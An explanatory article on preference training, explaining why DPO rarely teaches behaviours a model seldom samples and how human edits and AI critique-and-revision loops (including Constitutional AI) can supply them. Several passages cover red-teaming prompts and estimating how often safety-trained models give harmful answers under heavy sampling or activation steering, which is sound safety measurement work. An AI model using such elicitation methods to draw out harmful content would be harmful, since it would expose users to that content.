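# Human edits and AI revisions as preference data for responses a model rarely or never produces

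## Why a model's own samples can miss the wanted response

Preference training comes after pre-training, in which a large language model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and it teaches the model from comparisons. Developers collect two responses to a prompt and record which one a person or an AI judge considers better. In the standard procedure, the model in training supplies both responses. This works well for qualities the model already shows some of the time, such as a polite tone or a clear layout, because two samples will often differ in them. But if the model almost never produces a behaviour, usually neither response will have it, and the judge's choice then carries no information about it.

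One remedy is to obtain a better response by changing the model's original one (the draft). A person can correct the draft, producing an edit, or an AI system can criticise and rewrite it, producing a revision. Developers then train on pairs that compare the changed text with the draft.

### How preference training works

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and they call a response drawn this way a sample.

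Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual order of work. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which directly raises the probability of given target responses. Developers then draw two samples per prompt from the resulting model, and labellers mark one as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). A prompt with its two marked responses is a preference pair. From many such pairs the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The fit assumes that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. This assumption is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximise

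$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own samples, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and discourages it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

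Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has a known best solution: the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving this for $r$ expresses the reward in terms of the policy itself, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Let $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the ratio that records how much more or less likely a response has become since the start of training. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry model then gives the DPO loss:

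$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\theta$ is the policy's adjustable parameters; $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are as before. The loss falls as the ratio for the chosen response increases relative to the ratio for the rejected one. A training step therefore pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with most weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

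The KL penalty does not in itself keep a rare behaviour rare. Suppose the reference model produces a good kind of response once in 10,000 samples, and all other responses share the same lower reward. Under its formula, the ideal policy produces the good kind half the time once the reward gap reaches $\beta \ln 9{,}999$, or about $9.2\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the gap is 0.92, which corresponds to labellers preferring the good response in about 72% of comparisons. The difficulty is that training can learn about the reward gap only from pairs that contain the behaviour.

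### On-policy and off-policy text

A response is on-policy if the current policy would plausibly sample it, and off-policy if it comes from another source and the policy gives it very low probability. Researchers also apply these terms to training methods. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by whether they draw new responses from the policy as it changes, and classes ordinary DPO, which learns from a fixed dataset, as offline. A fixed dataset can still be close to on-policy at the start of training, if the reference model wrote it, and become more off-policy as the policy changes.

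Online DPO prevents that drift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop that draws $K$ responses per prompt from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, applies the DPO loss, and repeats with the updated policy. Because each round samples from the current policy, the data always match it, but the procedure can only teach behaviour that already appears among the $K$ samples.

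Training on responses from humans or proprietary models is very common, according to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026). Rafailov and colleagues' standard recipe draws both responses in each pair from the reference model. When a dataset comes from another model that is unavailable, they first train the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce its mismatch with the data.

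### Too rare to sample

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Nearly every string is in a language model's support in this strict sense, because the final softmax exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the sum of the exponentials, and an exponential is never exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Invisible Leash* and add that many correct responses are so improbable that finite sampling will not reveal them. When researchers say that a response is outside a model's support, they usually mean that it is too rare to sample. The practical support is the set of responses likely enough to appear in a feasible number of samples, so it depends on how many samples can be drawn.

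Consider a user who pastes in a budget and asks for a covering letter to send with it. The budget's lines add up to 48,200, but the total at the bottom is 42,800. The model writes a fluent letter that repeats the wrong total without mentioning the error. The wanted response points out the discrepancy and then supplies the letter. Suppose the model flags the error once in 10,000 samples.

Suppose a developer who wants to teach this behaviour collects 10,000 prompts of the same kind and draws two samples for each. About 2 of the 20,000 samples will flag the error. In the remaining 9,998 or so pairs, neither letter mentions the error, so the labels reflect tone, length or formatting. Drawing sixteen samples per prompt gives 160,000 samples and about 16 flags. If $p$ is the rate per sample, the chance of at least one flag in $n$ samples for a single prompt is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000,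 this is 0.02% for two samples and 0.16% for sixteen.

A thousand useful pairs would take about ten million samples, and a person or a program would have to check every one. Even with enough compute to generate them, errors in checking can be a problem. If a judge wrongly credits one ordinary letter in 1,000 with flagging the error, it returns about ten false finds for every real one. Wu and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own measurements, because even infrequent false acceptances can distort the results when the number of samples is large.

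### Measuring a rate close to zero

The figure of 1 in 10,000 was an assumption. In practice the developer has to measure the rate, and small tests are a poor guide. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one response per request, choosing the most likely token at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The arithmetic is the same for wanted responses, so one that is missing from a small test may appear with more samples, or may still be missing after 10,000.

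The direct way to estimate $p$ is to draw $n$ samples and divide the number of hits by $n$. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes that the number of draws needed to see a hit grows in proportion to $1/p$. When $p$ is far below $1/n$, the estimate is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that the estimate then cannot distinguish a rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. At the rate in the budget example, 10,000 samples still leave a 37% chance of no hit.

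With 95% confidence, zero hits in $n$ samples put the true rate below about $3/n$. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ misses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on this "rule of 3" for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. For zero successes in 8,192 samples, Wu and colleagues calculate an exact bound of about 3.7 in 10,000, more than three times the rate in the budget example. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 samples without a hit.

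The rule assumes that draws are independent and share one rate, but rates differ between prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sample from it shows a given behaviour. They find that the prompts with the highest probabilities often account for much of the total risk. A pooled test therefore bounds only the average rate. Suppose that one budget prompt in 1,000 leads to a flag in 10% of samples and the others never do. The average is again 1 in 10,000, but all the useful pairs now come from ten of the 10,000 prompts, perhaps those with the crudest errors, and training gives the policy no example of the behaviour on the rest.

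Importance sampling can measure a rare rate with fewer draws. The idea is to sample from a different distribution $q$ that produces the behaviour more often, and then to correct for the change by weighting each hit:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ shows the behaviour}]\;\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}, \qquad y_i \sim q.$$

Angell and colleagues build $q$ by activation steering. They subtract the model's average internal activations on safe examples from those on unsafe examples, and add the difference to the activations while the model generates. They also blend the token probabilities of the steered and original models, and switch to the original model partway through the response. This keeps $q$ close to the original model so that the weights do not vary wildly. They could estimate probabilities on the order of 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, and overall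 they matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

Other estimators are less accurate for very rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search for triggering inputs frequently return zero for the rarest events, and that a method called QLD overestimates probabilities, especially those of the rarest events. Even an accurate estimate would not supply training data from the unaltered policy, because the hits that importance sampling finds come from a steered model and are still just as improbable under the original policy.

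### A bandit that never draws its best arm

Online training draws new samples at every step but can still miss the best response, as Li, Oh and Li (2025) showed in a small experiment in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They used a bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Their bandit had 1,000 arms, with one adjustable parameter each, and the starting policy gave very low probability to the arm with the highest reward. In each of 5,000 iterations, the policy made 64 draws, which formed 32 preference pairs, and DPO updated the parameters. The policy never drew the best arm and ended with its probability concentrated on an inferior one.

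In the run's 320,000 draws, an arm whose probability stayed at 1 in 10,000 would have come up about 32 times, so the best arm must have been rarer than this at the start or have become rarer early on. DPO tends to make an undrawn arm rarer. Each update changes only the parameters of the two arms in a pair, but the softmax divides by a sum over all arms, so an undrawn arm's probability shrinks as a frequent winner's parameter climbs. Later draws are then even less likely to include it.

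Theoretical work describes the same obstacle. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) cites worst-case proofs that use a two-armed bandit whose starting policy is unlikely to draw the better arm even once. The paper's own result is more favourable, but it requires each batch to exceed a threshold set by coverage, a measure of how much a policy's samples reveal about the ideal policy. Above that threshold, every update makes the policy's next samples more informative, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. A learner that has only samples from the starting policy improves much more slowly. The guarantee does not apply to batches below the threshold, which may be too small to contain a signal.

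Learning is harder in the bandit than in a language model in one respect, because the bandit's arms share no parameters. A language model's responses share all of them, so training on one response changes the probability of others. Tajwar and colleagues find that on-policy sampling is especially useful when high-reward responses are unlikely under the reference model, because it can shift probability towards them gradually. For the budget letter, this would require intermediate steps. Perhaps one letter in 100 ends by advising the user to check the figures before sending. If the judge prefers such letters, training makes them common, and explicit flags may become less rare too. But if the judge prefers brisk and confident letters, training on those could make the wanted response even rarer.

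### Remedies that still rely on sampling

Drawing more samples is enough when the behaviour is only moderately rare and a program can check each response with little compute. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved none of a set of dice puzzles within four attempts each, 54% within 2,048 and all of them within 8,192. A version trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers solved 18% on the first attempt and all of them within 32.

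Across their full set of tests, a later version of the trained model solved 48 questions that the original had failed at the full sampling budget, but failed 175 that the original had solved. In a separate comparison using one starting model and one mathematics dataset, SFT kept or widened the range of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while a reinforcement learning method narrowed it on four. This is indirect evidence that supplied text can widen what a model can produce, but it comes from mathematics problems and from SFT rather than preference pairs.

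Better prompts can also make a behaviour easier to find. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary, non-adversarial rewordings of a request shifted the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. A developer could add "check the arithmetic first" to the budget request, collect the letters that now flag the error, and pair them with the original request for training. Adding the instruction is enough if the model can find the error but does not look for it, and if users' requests will include the same instruction. Without the instruction, the model is still unlikely to produce the collected letters, so they are off-policy as training data for the original request, even though the same model wrote them.

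Exploration bonuses change the training loss so that the policy samples more widely. In one variant from Li and colleagues, the extra term lowers the policy's probability on responses that the reference model often produces, which raises it on others. All three of their variants found the best arm in the bandit. Li and colleagues also prove that the usual theoretical form of earlier bonuses has no effect on the resulting policy under a KL penalty, although practical versions had worked because they used approximations.

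They also tested their bonuses on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They removed the mathematics problems that the model solved within two samples and trained it on the remaining 12,000, with and without a bonus. They then measured the share of test problems for which the model gave at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Averaged over three benchmarks, this share was 56.9% with plain DPO and between 61.9% and 62.8% with a bonus.

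That is a real gain, but the filter was mild. A problem that the model solves in 30% of samples would pass it about half the time, so correct solutions to many of the 12,000 problems were probably far more common than 1 in 10,000. Li and colleagues describe the regions that their method reaches as moderately underrepresented. A bonus also moves probability away from common responses without favoring any particular uncommon one. In the bandit, fewer than 1,000 options could receive that probability. A request for a covering letter has vastly more uncommon replies, and very few of them mention the total.

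A person who reads the draft can add the missing sentence in a minute or two. Editing all 10,000 drafts would give 10,000 pairs that contain the wanted behaviour, compared with about 2 from sampling twice per prompt, and an AI reviser might do the same work at far lower cost. But the edited letter is very improbable under the policy, and the DPO loss depends only on how likely the edited letter is relative to the draft. The loss can therefore fall because the draft has become less likely, while the edited letter remains as improbable as before. The claim that DPO can never learn off-policy responses may be too strong, but training on a pair that contains the wanted behaviour may still not teach it. The question is whether the training method can use edits and revisions to teach behaviour that sampling rarely produces.

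## Collecting human edits and rewrites

A developer who wants a warning about the wrong total to accompany the covering letter can pay someone to write one. The choice of drafts and the instructions given to editors largely determine whether their edits add the missing behaviour or only tidy the prose.

### From draft to recorded pair

The first step is to sample a draft. If the edits are meant to teach the policy about its own faults, the draft should come from the policy or a recent version of it. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset with a different purpose. NVIDIA wanted to train separate critique and edit models that could handle drafts of varying quality, so it took drafts from a wide range of other developers' models as well as its own. Such edits are less well suited to preference training, because they correct mistakes that the policy may not make.

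The developer then decides which drafts to edit and who edits them. At NVIDIA, three to five annotators wrote feedback on each response, opening with a fixed phrase that rated it from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The team kept the three pieces of feedback that agreed most and gave them to a separate pool of annotators, who edited the response. It excluded from editing drafts that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, and drafts rated not helpful, because they would have needed complete rewriting. The resulting dataset has feedback on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

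That filter makes sense for general quality, but it could discard the budget letter, because a fluent letter looks helpful to anyone who does not add up the lines. A developer who wants one rare behaviour would do better to send editors every draft written for a prompt that calls for it.

Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, asked annotators at Amazon to score a response, list its good and bad points with reference to specific sentences, and then revise it accordingly. The revision had to reflect every point in the critique and make no other changes. A second annotator reviewed each record. For the budget letter, the instruction might be to compare the total with the lines, report any difference in a note above the letter, and change the letter only if it depends on the total.

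Each record needs at least the prompt, the draft and the edit, and should identify the model version that wrote the draft. NVIDIA's editors also summarized their changes. The team then used a language model to check which pieces of feedback the summary addressed, and dropped the feedback it didn't address from the data for its editing model.

Editors leave some drafts unchanged. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel et al., 2024) used machine translations that professional translators had corrected, a practice known as post-editing. The translators had left 6.4% of the German drafts and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. These records are useless for DPO because the chosen and rejected responses are the same text, so their log-ratios cancel and the loss stays at $\log 2$ for any policy. An unchanged draft can still serve as a target for SFT if the editor actually approved it, so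 it helps to mark approved drafts separately from those that nobody checked. A third case is a draft that the editor checked without noticing an error, such as a budget letter with the wrong total.

### Light edits, full rewrites and critiques

A light edit of the budget letter adds one sentence at the top: "The lines in your budget add up to 48,200, but the total at the bottom is 42,800." The editor spends most of their time checking the sum. The rest of the letter stays the same, so the two versions differ almost only in the wanted behaviour.

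This stops working when the fault affects the whole draft. Suppose the letter also assures the reader that the project fits within a limit of 45,000. If the lines are right, that claim is false, and a note at the top would contradict the letter below it. The editor may have to write a new response that asks which figure is correct and offers a letter without the claim. A rewrite like this can contain almost anything the editor can think of, but it takes much longer. It also brings in the editor's vocabulary, sentence length and layout, and the preference label doesn't separate these from the change that mattered.

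Baichuan, a Chinese developer, limits how much its annotators have to write. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) calls it unrealistic and uneconomical to expect annotators always to produce high-quality responses to tasks that need expertise or creativity. Baichuan's annotators instead rank several sampled responses and edit the best one only if it falls short of a set standard. They can consult an AI-written critique to work faster.

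Annotators asked to edit a response may rewrite it instead. Jin and colleagues give an example in which a user asks why hydrogen peroxide comes in coloured bottles. The draft has two clumsy sentences about light and heat. In the critique, the annotator asks only for more on the importance of proper storage, but the new version has four sentences, keeps almost none of the draft's wording, and adds that brown bottles block ultraviolet light. This answer is much better, but it breaks the rule against changes that the critique does not mention.

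A third option is for one person to write a critique and for someone else, or the policy itself, to revise the draft. For the budget letter, the critique could be as short as "the total does not match the lines; tell the user". This saves scarce experts time because they only have to find the fault, not write the correction. The revision's novelty comes from what the critic notices, but its distance from the draft depends on who writes it. If the policy writes it, the wording will probably be closer to the policy's usual style than a stranger's would be. The risk is that whoever revises the draft can misread or ignore the critique.

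### Why an edit implies a preference

In ordinary preference collection, a labeller chooses between two existing responses. Berger and colleagues point out that an editor instead starts with one text and writes a second that is intended to be better. The preference comes before the second text, which in their view makes edits reliable preferences by construction.

Julia Kreutzer and colleagues found in 2018 that annotators agreed with each other less when they ranked pairs of translations than when they rated single translations on a five-point scale. One translation may be more fluent and the other more faithful, or they may differ in formality or terminology. An annotator choosing between two plausible versions must decide how much each quality counts, and annotators weigh these qualities differently. An editor can often avoid the trade-off by fixing what is wrong and keeping the rest.

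That evidence supports edits only indirectly, because Kreutzer and colleagues compared rankings with ratings, not with edits. Comparisons can also be reliable under stricter conditions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for pairwise judgments of chatbot responses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of that agreement comes from filtering, since they screened their annotators, kept only the three closest judgments for each pair, and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. Reliability matters less for the budget letter anyway, because sampled pairs almost never contain a flag to compare.

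An edit also records a single person's preference. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, give a condition under which edits follow the Bradley-Terry model that DPO assumes. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user changes draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective. Their condition is

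$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

Users must turn $y$ into $y'$ more often than the reverse, by the same factor by which the ideal policy favours $y'$. The same two texts can become a pair in two ways: the reference model samples $y$ and the user changes it into $y'$, or the reference model samples $y'$ and the user changes it into $y$. Let $a = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability of the first route, and let $b$, the same product with $y$ and $y'$ swapped, be the probability of the second. The probability that $y'$ is the edited version is then $a/(a+b)$, and the condition above fixes the ratio of $a$ to $b$:

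$$\frac{a}{a+b} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{a}{b}\right), \qquad \frac{a}{b} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

By the formula for the ideal policy, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $(r(x,y') - r(x,y))/\beta$, which is the Bradley-Terry form with rescaled rewards.

The condition fails when something other than quality makes one direction of change more likely. For example, cutting a paragraph is easier than writing one, so an editor in a hurry will shorten good drafts more often than the ideal policy would justify. Misra and colleagues also assume that the user has some chance, possibly small, of reaching the best response from any draft. That assumption fails for the budget letter if the editor never adds up the lines.

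### Partial repairs and unnecessary changes

NVIDIA ran into both problems. In the early rounds, editors often ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. In a sample of these disagreements, the researchers found that the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. Wang and colleagues attribute this to incentives, because an editor who admits that a draft has a serious fault has to do more work, while a feedback writer does not. The faulty edits shortened drafts by an average of 122 characters, whereas edits that annotators redid according to the feedback lengthened them by an average of 33. Such editors are therefore likely to leave out behaviours that require an extra sentence.

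One of the dataset's examples shows the other fault. The draft is a list of facts about "tourism marriage", and one reviewer says the item on unique experiences is unnecessary. The good edit deletes that item and changes almost nothing else. The bad edit also deletes it, but then removes an item on the local economy, adds a sentence on vendor prices and ends with a new paragraph on the legal paperwork. Some of these changes may be useful to a reader, but if the bad edit were paired with the original draft as preference data, all of them would count as improvements.

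An editor who notices the error in the budget might only replace 42,800 with 48,200 in the letter. The letter would then disagree with the attached budget, and the user would still not know about the error. Training on many such partial repairs would favour silent correction over telling the user. A developer can estimate how often editors do this by planting known errors in some of the drafts and counting how many the editors report.

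### Llama 3 and later disclosures

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected edited responses as preference data. For each prompt, Meta sampled one response from each of two models, and an annotator chose one and recorded how strongly they preferred it. Meta then encouraged the annotator to improve the chosen response, either by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback so it could revise the response. Part of the data therefore had three responses per prompt, with the edited response ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. In each round, Meta trained its reward model on all the preference data available but ran DPO mainly on the latest batches, because they matched the current policy better.

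This order gives more pairs per prompt, but the edit starts from the better of two sampled responses, so the annotator has less to fix and may feel less need to add something that neither response attempted. Meta also discarded samples whose responses were too similar. If that filter covered the edited responses, it would have removed the lightest edits, perhaps including a letter with one added sentence.

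In conversations where the model used tools such as a search engine, annotators instead compared two messages and edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. This is closer to what is needed for rare behaviours, because annotators supply an edit when the model fails to produce a good message. Meta had first trained the model on synthetic examples of basic tool use so that annotators would have fewer edits to make.

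For questions about images, Meta asked annotators to correct inaccuracies in the chosen response because these tasks require high accuracy. Editing was optional because it takes time that annotators could spend on more comparisons. Separately, Meta had people or its best models rewrite and verify a small set of responses for image tasks, and found that DPO on this set significantly improved human evaluations. Because the set mixed human and machine rewrites, we can't tell from this result how much the human rewrites contributed.

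The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (ByteDance, 2025) describes a similar step for a model that handles images and text. Annotators rate several responses on a five-point scale, then pick the one that needs the least editing and correct or improve it. The stated purpose is to make up for the lack of diversity in a limited number of samples. But choosing the response that needs the least editing also keeps the correction small.

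### Edits that users make anyway

People who write with an AI assistant edit its drafts every day. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treat these edits as free feedback and measure the user's effort by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. Misra and colleagues extend the idea to the logs of writing and coding assistants. They argue that the edits should be of reasonable quality, since users have a stake in the result.

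Edits are subject to selection effects even when users have a stake in the text. A user who finds a draft hopeless may give up or write a new prompt instead of editing it, and a user in a hurry may send a passable draft unchanged. Many edits also reflect personal taste. Gao and colleagues give the example of a user who likes bullet points, and note that the same person may want an informal tone for family and a formal one for colleagues. If a developer pools such edits across users, the data can include changes that other users would consider mistakes.

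The budget letter poses a more basic problem, because the log won't contain the wanted response however many users it covers. A user who spots the wrong total will correct the budget, and the letter if necessary, and then send both. They have no reason to add a note telling themselves about an error they have just found. A user who does not spot the error changes nothing. The same problem applies to any behaviour whose value lies in telling users what they do not know.

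Both papers tested their methods on simulated users, so their experiments cannot show how strong these effects are. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user with assigned tastes. When they asked it to edit a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already matched those tastes, so they had to ask it first whether the draft needed any edits. Real users probably edit too little, because leaving a draft alone saves them work.

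### How far editors move from the draft

In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) measured how closely human edits follow the draft in 24,220 English-to-Hindi translations at Amazon. Editors had corrected the output of an older translation system, and Amazon wanted to use their work to train a newer, stronger model. The researchers used translation edit rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the reference text, here the human edit.

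| Measure | Older system's draft | Newer model's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean edit rate to the human edit | 0.426 | 0.517 |
| Median edit rate to the human edit | 0.379 | 0.500 |
| Share of segments in which this text was closer to the human edit | 55.3% | 23.7% |

In the remaining 21.0% of segments, the two were equally close. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that editors correct the text in front of them rather than translate afresh. They reason that independent human translations would be about equally far from both systems. This may not be true, because one system's style may be closer to how people translate. A control group of translators working from a blank page would have settled the question. But the result fits their explanation, since the edits resemble the weaker system's output.

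A mean of 0.426 is still about 43 changes per 100 words, which is not light editing. The researchers had first used a classifier to keep only edits that modernised the style or fixed punctuation, so the edits were selected partly because they changed the wording. The rate was 0.136 in Berger and colleagues' Russian training data, which included the unchanged drafts.

Berger and colleagues also measured how likely the edits and drafts were under the language model they planned to train. Another system had written the drafts, so neither text was a sample from that model. On the German test set, the edits were more likely than the drafts on average, with a log-probability per token of −0.516 compared with −0.565, and the edit was the more likely text in 57.8% of pairs.

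A small edit can introduce a very rare behaviour if the behaviour fits into a sentence that someone can add, remove or replace. In a 200-word letter, the 17-word warning about the total gives an edit rate of about 0.08, far below the Hindi average, but the policy produces such a warning only once in 10,000 samples. The Hindi edits changed many more words, mostly to say the same thing in a different style. Editors who start with a finished text and have reasons to keep most of it are much less likely to introduce behaviours that need a different plan, such as asking a question before writing anything or abandoning the draft's main argument.

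The closeness of the edits to the drafts also affects what a model learns. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to reproduce NVIDIA's human edits from the draft and the feedback, it returned about 30% of drafts unchanged. They suspect that copying was a shortcut, because the human edits keep most of the draft's early tokens, so a copy predicts most of the target correctly. In the budget letter, 200 of the 217 words are the same before and after the edit.

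## Running an AI critique-and-revision loop

A language model can both critique and revise a draft. A developer gives it the draft and a written principle, asks what is wrong with the draft, and then asks for a corrected version. The best-known form of this loop comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train, without any human labels for harmfulness, an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why.

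### The supervised phase of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI has a supervised phase and a reinforcement learning phase, and only the supervised phase uses revisions. That phase starts from a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so the model often complied with harmful requests. Bai and colleagues took 42,496 prompts from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful responses, and generated another 140,335 with a language model.

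For each prompt, the helpful model writes a draft response. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the draft recommends an app. A program then picks one of 16 written principles at random, each made up of a critique request and a revision request. In this example, the critique request is to identify specific ways in which the draft is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model answers that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The revision request is to rewrite the draft without the harmful content, and the model produces a response that advises against the hacking.

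The model sometimes wrote a critique when prompted for a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by placing worked examples of critiques and revisions at the start of the context.

The program then replaces the draft with the revision and repeats the cycle with a newly drawn principle. Four cycles per prompt produced about 731,000 revisions. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model on these, pairing each revision with the original prompt and leaving out the draft, principle and critique. The fine-tuned model therefore learns to give the revised kind of response straight away. To preserve helpfulness, they also trained it on two of the helpful model's responses to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

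The paper is inconsistent about which revisions it used for fine-tuning. Its introduction says the final revisions, but its methods section says the revisions from every cycle. The methods section is probably right, because the paper also describes models trained on all revisions up to the first, second, third or fourth.

### One cycle on the budget letter

For the covering letter with the wrong total, the principle could be: "Check whether the figures in the user's documents agree, and tell the user if they don't." A good critique would point out that the lines add up to 48,200, that the letter repeats a total of 42,800, and that the user hasn't been warned. The revision adds one sentence above the letter about the discrepancy. The training example pairs the user's original request with the revised response.

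The share of revisions that contain the warning depends on how often the critique finds the error and how often the revision then reports it. If the critique finds the error in 70% of drafts and the revision reports it in 90% of those cases, 63% of revisions contain the warning. 10,000 prompts would then yield 6,300 useful examples, compared with about 2 from sampling twice per prompt. Even if the critique found the error in only 5% of drafts, the loop would yield 450 examples, although the developer would need some way to pick them out.

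Drawing principles at random would work poorly for this task, so a developer who wants one particular behaviour should assign the principle that describes it. Most of Bai and colleagues' principles overlap, so almost any of them can prompt the model to remove harmful advice. But if only one of 16 principles concerned figures, the chance of drawing it at least once in four cycles would be $1-(15/16)^4$, or about 23%. A later principle about brevity might also lead the model to delete the warning again.

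In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the loop on 1,000 adversarial prompts, without training any model on the results. One version ran four cycles with general principles, following Bai and colleagues. The other sorted each prompt into a legal theme, such as fraud or discrimination, and ran a single cycle with the matching articles of the French penal code. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each response was harmful.

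| Model | Harmful drafts | Harmful after four cycles with general principles | Harmful after one cycle with matching laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |

One cycle with a relevant rule did better than four cycles with general rules and took less than half the time. The revision request in the legal version was also stricter, for example ruling out harmful content even in fiction, which may explain part of the difference. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, still gave harmful responses to more than a fifth of the prompts.

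### More cycles, with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues scored drafts and revisions with a preference model, a reward model they had trained on human comparisons. Average harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. On reading the responses, the researchers found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later gains were less obvious. They warn that the preference model is less well calibrated at high scores, so the steady rise may overstate the benefit of the later revisions.

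A model asked for criticism tends to give some whether or not the text needs it, so extra cycles can lead to unnecessary changes. In an example from the paper's appendix, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the draft gives practical tips. The first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this response perfect, and the second revision barely changes it. The fourth critique is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the user never mentioned children, and the fourth revision omits the statement that theft is illegal.

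A simple safeguard is to revise only when the draft needs it. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model rates its draft from 1 to 5 on each principle, then critiques and revises it only if a rating falls below 3. This saves computation and protects good drafts, but if the model misses the wrong total when rating its draft, it will never reach the revision step.

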